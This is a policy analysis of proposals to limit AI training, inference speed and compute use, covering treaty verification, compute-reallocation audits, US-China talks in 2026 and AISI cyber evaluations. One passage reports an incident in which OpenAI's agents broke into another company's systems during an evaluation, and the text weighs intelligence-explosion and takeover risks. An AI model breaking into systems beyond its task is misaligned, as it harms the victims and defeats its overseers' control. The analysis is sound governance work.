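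Plan A could still lead to a speed limit, since it leaves much to later negotiation. Under the plan, as quoted in *total research transparency would be nice*, the parties let each other see all AI research, and if one of them dislikes something, they talk and perhaps agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half of a deal, because the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. That seems a fair complaint about speed. If China wanted to slow down a very fast American system that had passed every check on training, both governments could see the system, but they would have no agreed way to settle the dispute.

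### Why they would leave inference alone

Scher and colleagues want to stop training before it produces a dangerous model. They argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, and that the controls on inference would be "more invasive". Only a few companies carry out large training runs, each of which takes weeks or months, but inference serves millions of customers, so a state that wanted to control it closely would have to watch what ordinary people and businesses do with their computers.

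Models already in wide use also provide some practical evidence, since they have not yet taken over. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement would like to ban all new models but is content to let existing ones run. He thinks widely deployed models probably would not contribute to a loss of human control, however people combined or configured them.

This argument gets weaker as models improve. Scher and colleagues themselves note that OpenAI's reasoning models are an early sign that capability may come to depend less on training. They also extend their warning about inference to any model that can do a substantial part of AI development, since it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

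By late 2026 some of the people behind Plan A were asking for limits on inference used for AI research and development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, as evidence that development at full speed is unsafe. As a stopgap in the United States, he suggests banning the use of models made after January 2026 for AI research and development, or making companies wait six months before they use a new model for it. He also suggests limiting spending on computing for AI research to zero, or to 10% of total computing spending at the end of 2026. A company's customers could still run its newest model as fast as they liked, but its own researchers could not use it to build the next one. "Leaving inference free" therefore no longer describes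 this camp's position exactly, because they object to inference that speeds up AI development, whatever its speed in tokens per second.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) goes further and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. The United States would then try to negotiate either Plan A or MIRI's draft, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S.

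Much of the case is economic. A ban on large training runs denies people the benefits of future models, a loss that Scher and colleagues accept along with losses to industry and financial markets. But unlike a tight cap on speed per stream, it does not take away a service that people already use. Customers who pay extra for fast answers would notice such a cap first. MIRI also wants to offer access to AI infrastructure to persuade reluctant countries to join, and this offer would be worth less if the infrastructure had to run slowly.

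Some proposals would even push computing towards inference. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo suggested that companies might have to devote 80% of their computing to customers and 20% to research and development. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports on policy ideas that would move computing and skilled people into inference and new applications. A government worried about growth would find such a shift much easier to accept than a rule that makes every data centre run below capacity.

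Training is also easier to distinguish from inference than fast inference is from slow inference. In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step they combine their results, which means exchanging roughly one number per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per number, that is 140 gigabytes per step, and a large training run has many thousands of steps. A group of chips that only serves customers sends out text, at about four bytes per token. An eight-chip H100 server generating text at its theoretical maximum, about 56,600 tokens per second, would take a week to produce 140 gigabytes.

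With a gap this wide, the verifier can use crude instruments. A meter that is wrong by a factor of two will still separate most ordinary training from most ordinary inference, though it can't distinguish a stream running at 100 tokens per second from one running at 110. The categories overlap in places. Loading a model onto a server moves about as much data as a training step, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from large numbers of its own outputs, consists partly of inference. The comparison holds for today's usual training methods, but developers can change them, so an agreement that relied on it would need to keep up with new methods.

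Limits on training can use measures other than the number of operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which, for some months, nobody trains a model with a lower perplexity than today's. They think it would be good but less good than other options, in part because developers could game the score. Pachocki himself notes that it does not account for progress outside pre-training, the first and usually largest phase of training. Like a limit on training operations, a perplexity limit would not restrict how fast models run.

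### A limit on chips is also a limit on throughput

Neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A needs a rate cap to restrict total inference, because the supply of chips already limits it. A country's throughput ceiling can be calculated in the same way as a single chip's, using the combined rated FLOP/s of all its registered chips. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, this gives the following ceilings.

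| H100-equivalents | Rated FLOP/s | Tokens per second at full utilisation | At 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (largest unmonitored set in MIRI's draft) | 1.6 × 10^16 | 79,000 | 12,000 |
| 101,000 (Aguirre's cap for one system) | 10^20 | 500 million | 75 million |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 × 10^20 | 5 billion | 740 million |

At 100 tokens per second per agent, even the smallest of these amounts, 16 H100-equivalents, could run about 790 agents at full utilisation and about 120 at 15%. Running five million agents at that speed, which would be in line with Plan A's final stage, would take all the computing capacity in the second row.

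The token ceiling is somewhat loose. MIRI's companion treaty also rates chips by "total processing performance", which is operations per second multiplied by the bits in each input. An H100 therefore has the same rating at 8 bits as at 16, so an operator who switches to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the token ceiling without any change in the register. Switching to a model with half as many active parameters doubles it again.

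The register also does not limit speed per stream, so it does not address Aguirre's worry about an executive whose staff work a hundred times as fast as the executive does. But a chip limit does restrict how many such workers a country can have in total, which no limit on individual systems can do.

But a register alone does not stop the total from growing. If factories deliver twice as many chips and all of them go to declared sites, the throughput ceiling doubles without any violation. Plan A accepts considerable growth of this kind. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one participant prefers a variant he calls "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of chips and put less effort into holding back algorithms. He thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. A reply counts the variant among about five competitors to the published plan. Of the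 plans that would limit training and chips but leave inference free, Plan A* comes closest to a deliberate limit on throughput, and an inspector could check it by counting chips instead of measuring tokens.

### Lui's objection to relying on inference-only verification

Both plans need a way to show that chips are doing only inference. Amodo, which develops verification technology, gives this as an example of a claim that a company should be able to prove in its essay *AI Verification is needed*. Possible checks include zero-knowledge proofs and replaying a sample of the work.

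In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Lui warns the field against committing all or most of its technical and political effort to inference-only verification. She sees some use in the method and does not want the field to go straight to verifying training, but she is concerned about balance as interest in the inference-only approach grows. Inference-only verification can support a coordinated pause on all training. Training verification, which checks that a run stays within agreed limits, is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue.

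Both plans need a way to verify permitted training. MIRI's draft permits training below 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors to monitor most of it, so a device that can certify only that no training is taking place would not cover the whole agreement. The coalition would have to keep separate sites for permitted training and monitor them by other means. Plan A cannot move to its second stage until training can be verified. If nobody has built the tools by then, governments must either prolong the pause or let training resume on trust, and there will be heavy commercial pressure to resume. A strict inference-only rule would also hinder safety work, because a company that found a dangerous flaw in a permitted model could not retrain it on the monitored chips.

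The usual argument is that inference-only verification is quicker to build, and time is short. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Plan A's monitoring technology is one to two years from being ready. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that some simple measures to block training might take around a year to implement. Its guess is that developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that work around them, if they could find any, unless AI greatly accelerated the search. Governments could use that year to build something better. Kokotajlo wants engineers to start on kits that convert existing data centres to inference only.

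Limiting training without a quick verification method may be much more expensive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who stresses that he is not an expert, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would let operators turn the data centres back on. If he is right, the sooner inference-only verification is ready, the sooner existing services can resume, which is a strong reason to build it first.

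This is a weak reason to build it alone. Lui and Plan A both say that checking training is harder, which suggests that work on it should start early, even if negotiators will not need the results until later.

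## The case for regulating what computing is used for, and the case against limits

MIRI's draft and Plan A both separate training from inference, but AI companies also use inference for their own research. A verifier who knows only that a chip is running inference can't tell whether it is being used to serve a customer or to help build the next model. Some proposals would therefore regulate what companies use their computing for. Some people think governments should not impose any binding limits, at least for now.

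### Moving computing away from research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) gives a detailed plan for regulating use. In this field, "pacing" means deliberately slowing AI development. Under the plan, AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing among uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The companies would then shift computing from "capabilities" research, which makes models more powerful, to serving customers and safety research.

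Each company starts by logging every job on its chips. The log records who started the job, the type of chip and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens, whether the output later feeds into training, and the text of the conversation unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it. If an agent launches a research job, the log has to link the job to the agent.

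Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computing per hour. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and the internal inference that supports them. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. The company also estimates how much of its computing capacity sat idle.

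The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects it classified as non-capabilities work. At first the disclosure would be part of the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53. Dean and Larsen want to move it as soon as possible into financial reports or another channel where a false statement has real legal consequences.

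Their example shows one company before and after reallocation:

| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows together are the company's capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%. (The 1% follows from the other figures.)

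Customers would get more inference under this plan, about two and a half times as much if the company's total computing stayed the same. The company could use the extra inference to serve more users, allow longer reasoning or speed up streams. A GPU-hour counts the same whether the chip serves 148 people slowly or one person quickly, so the audit does not measure speed per stream.

The plan limits the average throughput available for research. A company with a million H100-equivalents and a 20% share could devote about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s to capabilities work, twice Aguirre's cap for a single system. But that amount grows as the company adds chips. A company that cut its research share from 66% to 20% would have as much computing for research as before once it had 3.3 times as many chips.

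In a blog version under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to put Plan A or MIRI's agreement in place. They published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail.

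### How good the audit would have to be

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their audit too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. This figure is an estimate for a proposed audit, not a trial result. If it means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reports being at a 15% cap could really be at 21%, which is two-fifths over the cap. In a fleet of a million H100-equivalents, the difference would be 60,000.

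The main concerns are that a company might record capabilities work under the wrong category or run work on computers outside the company. Neither requires an outright lie. Managers who need a low figure for capabilities work may interpret the categories loosely.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips needs audits of this kind, because companies could break nearly any rule by using computing that nobody effectively monitors. To enforce a waiting period like the one Westover suggests, an auditor has to check that no internal job runs the new model and that the company isn't doing its research through the version it sells to the public.

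Lifland also argues for limiting research, not just large training runs, because researchers could keep finding better algorithms while training is paused. Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and China could steal the algorithms in the meantime. MIRI's draft tries to address this weakness of limiting only training by restricting research directly.

The June 2026 forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* compares a cap on companies' internal research computing with token taxes, data-centre moratoriums and six-month training pauses, and prefers the cap. Of these, a token tax is the closest to a limit on inference, since it makes every output more expensive, including those unrelated to AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is the furthest from limiting inference, since one of its options for enforcing a temporary pause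 is to make companies spend all their computing on inference.

### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes reallocating computing only after AI companies pass set risk thresholds. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) responded on 6 August with *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* Under their plan, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and use careful analysis to set thresholds for them. Companies that passed a threshold would get incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

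The think tank isn't sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so it looked for preparations that would be worthwhile either way. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary by Fist, Khan and colleagues, gives five criteria. Measures should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They should have little downside, or be useful anyway, if the danger never appears. They should not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power. A general cap on inference speed would probably slow the spread of existing AI too much to meet the second criterion.

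Conditional rules have practical problems of their own. Lifland points out that they could make one company slow down while its competitor does not, or make the same company slow down one week and not the next. Someone must also measure whether a company has passed the threshold. Fist and colleagues expect their strategy to be impossible without preparation now, and among other things they want faster development of verification technology for agreements between parties that distrust each other. In practice, their plan and Dean and Larsen's both require early work on visibility and differ mainly on when the restrictions start.

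### The case against binding limits

Few people who make the arguments below reject every form of control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by Lifland, considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he supports a slower pace and has proposed legislation. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a halt would be a blunder because development would later resume from a worse position. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody knows how this would work and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed.

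The most direct argument against limits is that slowing AI delays its benefits. The Institute for Progress lists faster economic growth, new technologies and new cures for diseases. In September, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed what an 18-month pause would mean for cancer cures, and whether product liability could replace new rules. Even a temporary delay does serious harm, because people who die during it never receive the benefits. Whether a delay is justified depends mostly on how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and supporters and opponents of limits disagree about that much more than about the value of cures.

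Opponents also fear losing to a rival. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Amodei objects to a pause partly because authoritarian states could build advanced AI first.

This argument is weaker if Chinese companies depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked and use published ideas. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. It predicts that limits on American companies' computing would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

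The United States also has far more chips than China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the advantage at about nine to one, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly sixteen to one. At the lower ratio, if American companies cut capabilities research to 20% of their computing, they would still have 1.8 units for research for every unit of computing in China. They would stay ahead even if China used all its computing for research. But American companies compete with each other. If three of them held equal shares of the total, each would have 0.6 units for research, less than a Chinese project that pooled the country's chips. Parrack discusses pooling as an objection, along with a failure of export controls.

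These replies concern a slowdown that the United States carries out openly and can reverse. A treaty adds the risk that one side complies while the other secretly continues, so its safety depends on verification. David (in Somerville) writes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that taking even a few days to detect a violation could be too long, because by then an intelligence explosion might be over, or the cheating side might have moved its models and research elsewhere. Its author, who is not a verification expert, also thinks it would be very difficult to make verification highly reliable against a determined opponent.

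Verification methods are too immature for states to stake national security on a treaty today, but that does not justify delaying work on them. Leicht expects governments to try pacing eventually, and thinks they will choose a bad mechanism if nobody has developed a workable one. Secrecy makes verification harder to develop, because inspections that reassure a rival can also expose what a state wants to protect.

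### Power that outlasts its purpose

A body that can inspect every large data centre might keep its powers after the danger has passed, or use them to protect favoured companies. Fist and colleagues share this concern, warning against a regulatory apparatus that concentrates power in a few firms. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, raised a similar worry when it called Amodei's proposal for a slowdown an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

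Critics of Plan A have called its chip controls an "Orwellian dystopia". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten replies that the controls resemble those on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as drug factories and pharmacies do. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people never notice the system. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them. He guesses that chips would cost a few percent more.

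People could keep their phones and laptops, because training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, by an estimate Alexander cites. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might have to restrict it or require chips that can't train AI. Alexander also concedes a real loss of freedom, since after 2030 Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

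The comparison with medicines suits a register of chips better than it suits the remote controls in Plan A. Those controls would eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips in a data centre, whereas no foreign government can close an American pharmacy. Rules on use also go further than registration, because the logs that Dean and Larsen want would show who ran each job and often what they wrote. Companies already hold much of this information, but more people would have a reason to look at it. Drug controls also have no end date, so they do little to reassure people who fear that emergency powers will become permanent. An expiry date in the treaty would reassure them more.

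### Where governments stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but have not announced any limit on computing. On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and neither mentions computing or inference in describing the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

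Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly, saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

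The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although he had previously insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation. But WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the two countries would apply them. The guardrails could in principle include a limit on speed or computing, but there is no evidence that either government has proposed one.

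The United States restricts China's computing throughput without China's agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence. These export controls reduce how much AI China can run, but they don't provide a way for either side to inspect the other.

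At home, the American government relies on a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads or representatives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The newsletter thezvi reprints its text. Each company commits to internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees these measures. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The accord doesn't limit inference, FLOP/s or the share of computing used for research, although its external auditors could be a starting point for the disclosures that Dean and Larsen want.

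Two bills before Congress come closer to the subject because they cover models that companies run internally. Fist and colleagues say that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and that the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend incident reports to internal models. Neither requirement concerns speed, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's advisory brief does name operations per second as something inspectors could examine.

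Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

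## Whether slower or smaller inference would reduce the danger

People who want an AI agreement disagree about whether limiting inference speed would improve safety. A rate cap could slow individual agents, reduce the number that run at once, leave less computation for each answer, or slow the production of training data for new models. The size of each effect depends on whether the cap applies to the speed of each stream or to total throughput.

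### Slower agents, and more of them

Slowing an agent helps most when people have to react to it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lets agents attack a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and requires different skills, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. A human expert would need about 20 hours, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. An agent that writes 7 tokens per second instead of 100 takes about 14 times as long to write the same text, which gives defenders more time to notice it. Slower agents would also help Aguirre's overwhelmed chief executive.

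An operator can respond to a speed limit by running more agents. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents writing 100 tokens per second each. If a treaty halves their speed and the company doubles their number, total throughput stays at 100,000 tokens per second.

| Task | 1,000 agents at 100 tokens per second | 2,000 agents at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of 3.6 million tokens, each step depending on the last | 10 hours | 20 hours |
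| 10,000 independent attempts of 360,000 tokens each | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| A project that spends 30% of its time on a chain | 10 hours | 13 hours |

The chain takes twice as long because the extra agents have nothing to do until the current step is finished. The independent attempts lose nothing. For a mixed project, if s is the share of the original time spent on the chain, and the operator cuts speed by a factor of k and runs k times as many agents:

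new time ÷ old time = 1 + s × (k − 1)

A per-stream speed cap could even increase the total amount of work, because an operator who had prioritized speed and then had to slow down could get far more tokens from the same chips. In the SemiAnalysis example from the first section, cutting the speed per user to about a tenth raised each chip's throughput about thirtyfold.

The table is generous to large teams, because it assumes that agents divide work at no cost. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for the speed-up when m equal subtasks run in parallel:

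speed-up = m × c ÷ (c + a + g)

Here c is the time for one subtask, a the time to assign the work and g the time to combine the results. If ten agents each do a one-hour subtask, and assigning the work and combining the results take six minutes each, they finish 8.3 times as fast as one agent would, rather than ten times. The overhead can also grow with the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency does not scale linearly as agents are added without a structure for coordinating them.

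Some tasks are so hard to divide that adding agents makes the result worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same tools and total computation. On financial analysis, which splits into separate questions, the best team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a game that requires planning in sequence, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. The experiment measured success rather than time, and the statistical model built from it explains only a little over a third of the variation. Still, the results suggest that a company can't always make up for slow agents by adding more.

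AI research includes both parallel and sequential work. A team can run many experiments at once, but it needs the results before it can design the next round, and an agent waiting for an experiment gains nothing from writing faster. Kim and colleagues tested software engineering but not AI research, so their results are only a rough guide to how well AI research can be divided among agents. If a third of the work were writing and reasoning that had to be done in sequence, cutting speed from 100 to 7 tokens per second and running 14 times as many agents would make the research take more than five times as long. If only 2% of the work were sequential in this way, the research would take about a quarter longer.

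### Fewer agents at once

A low enough cap on total throughput prevents the operator from making up for slow agents by running more of them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) explains that more inference computing lets a malicious user process data faster and run many copies of a model in parallel, for example in cyberattacks or personalised disinformation campaigns.

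AISI found that the computation an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A system at Aguirre's cap, running a model with 100 billion active parameters, could generate 500 million tokens per second. At one billion tokens per week of human work, it could do about 43,000 person-weeks of work a day, roughly the output of 300,000 people, on tasks the model can do. A cap meant to prevent a sudden, large increase in AI labour would have to be much lower.

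The cap becomes stricter if better performance comes from longer reasoning. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. Aguirre's cap would then allow about 7,100 copies at a hundred times human pace, instead of 710,000.

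A throughput cap is much less effective against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord gives the example of someone who steals a model to get information about chemical or biological weapons. The thief does not need to serve millions of customers and can use a lot of computation on a few questions.

### Less computation per answer

A rate cap limits the computation behind an answer only if the answer has a deadline:

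computation per answer ≤ permitted rate × time allowed

The cap therefore restrains a cyberattack that must finish before defenders respond, but not a slow search for a weapon design or a better training algorithm.

Inference computation matters more for some tasks than for others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger token budgets than usual, let them summarise their earlier work when it got too long, and let them answer more than once. The budgets cover both the tokens a model reads and those it writes.

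| Test | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
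| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varies widely. The usual budgets for the software tests are already large, so the small gains there don't show that computation is unimportant. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software performance by about 25%.

Computation can also go into one long attempt or several shorter ones run in parallel. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools, and least on tasks where it works in an environment that changes as it acts. The latter tasks include much of the work that worries governments, such as hacking and programming, so a limit on speed per stream would have some effect on them even if parallel attempts were unlimited.

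Performance depended most strongly on computation in the cyber tests. No model AISI tested could complete the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also measured the 80% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow cyber tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million.

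Using twenty times the computation made the horizon seven times as long. If the relationship is smooth, halving the 50-million-token budget would shorten the horizon from 14 hours to about 9. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons double every 4.7 months, so ordinary progress would make up the loss in about three months, and sooner on the steeper trend that AISI finds at larger budgets. Measured by success rate, the loss looks smaller still, because AISI found that each doubling of tokens adds about the same absolute amount, and halving the budget removes one such gain. To make a lasting difference, a limit on computation per answer would need to cut that computation tenfold or more, and the limit would then have to keep falling.

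### What Ord and Heim conclude about the rules

These gains create a problem for agreements that limit only training. Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. The first figure is the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban and the second is Aguirre's limit, so a model that MIRI would allow might perform, on some tasks, like the largest that Aguirre would allow.

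Ord cites an estimate that using 10,000 times more inference improves performance as much as using about 80 to 10,000 times more training. His thousandfold example falls within that range, but he warns that performance often stops improving after a few tenfold increases in inference. Few people could afford to use the model this way for everything, because each answer would cost 10,000 times as much as usual.

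Ord would keep limits on training, since heavily trained models also benefit from longer reasoning and will probably remain the most capable. His suggestions include a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models further trained to make good use of large amounts of inference, and regulation based on tested capability, with generous inference budgets in the tests. Pistillo and colleagues also see a case for considering the computation behind a single answer alongside training, but doubt that it is practical, because developers rarely publish the figures and researchers know less about how inference relates to capability than they do about training.

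Ord and Heim's work supports widening what the rules cover, but not a rate cap in particular, because a very slow model that runs for a month poses the problem they describe as much as a fast one does.

### When running a model is part of training it

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to distinguish running a model from training it. The model produces many trial outputs, called rollouts, for a set of problems. A program or another model scores the rollouts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer has to generate new rollouts repeatedly because each update changes the model. The rollouts run on the same software that serves customers.

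*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the computation into three parts and defines the share that goes into changing the weights:

update fraction = updates ÷ (trial outputs + updates + scoring)

Generating trial outputs takes most of the chip time. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it took 91% of processing time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that it can take 70% of computing resources. The developers of the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) used 20 servers to generate trials and 8 to train on them. They estimate that inference took about five times as much computing as training in that run and fourteen times as much in another.

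By the standard operation count in *GradAlign* (2026), however, training on a token takes about six FLOP per parameter, three times as many as generating it. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) adds two FLOP per parameter for scoring.

| Source | What it counts | Share spent on generating trials |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes*, mathematics | Processing time | 91% |
| *History Rhymes*, code | Processing time | 84% |
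| *SortedRL* | Computing resources | 70% |
| *Olmo 3*, two runs | Use of chips for inference and training | 83% and 93% |
| *Learning-Zone Energy*, training on every trial | Operations | 20% |
| *Learning-Zone Energy*, training on the most useful 40% | Operations | 31% |

Generation uses a lot of chip time but few operations because the chips spend most of that time reading weights from memory. A limit on the number of chips therefore mainly restricts the trials, while a cap on the FLOP/s actually performed could mainly restrict the updates.

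*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that uses 95% of its computing for trial outputs and 5% for updates. This hypothetical split is based on a guess that a state might leave 5% of its computing undeclared, not on measurements of how developers train.

With such a split, a throughput cap on inference would slow training considerably. If trials and updates take turns and the cap halves the rate of the trials, a 100-day run takes 195 days. A ban on training alone would forbid the run outright, but an inspector who looked only for updates would be looking for a twentieth of the computation. If a numerical limit counted only updates, MIRI's 10^24 FLOP would allow 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total for this kind of training, so the drafters would have to count the trials as well. The ban still has an advantage, because without the updates the model learns nothing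 from its trials, however many it produces.

Speed per stream also matters for reinforcement learning. In simple versions, the update can't begin until the longest trial is finished. A trial of 32,000 tokens, the maximum length for Olmo 3, takes about five minutes at 100 tokens per second and 76 minutes at 7. A thousand such steps in a row would take 53 days at the slower speed, instead of less than four. Overlapping the trials with the updates, as the Olmo 3 developers do, would reduce the delay.

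Trial outputs can also become training data for a new model. Ord describes a loop in which a developer improves a model's answers with extra inference, trains a new model to give equally good answers without it, and then repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way from 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Within 36 hours, it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. With half the throughput, that would have taken about three days. Ord is unsure whether the loop would work for language models, which have no simple equivalent of winning a game. If it does, a throughput cap would slow the loop but would not limit how far it goes.

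### What slower inference would cost

The effect on users depends on which limit a treaty sets. A 500-token answer takes five seconds at 100 tokens per second and 71 seconds at human pace, 7 tokens per second. If the model first writes 16,000 tokens of reasoning, the user would wait 38 minutes at human pace instead of less than three. That delay would ruin most interactive services, but overnight jobs could continue by running more streams in parallel and might become cheaper.

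Emergencies are harder to plan for, because a hospital or a team defending a network may need one good answer immediately and can't replace a fast stream with ten slow ones. The HealthBench result suggests that medical users would lose little from a limit on computation per answer, but they would still notice a limit on speed.

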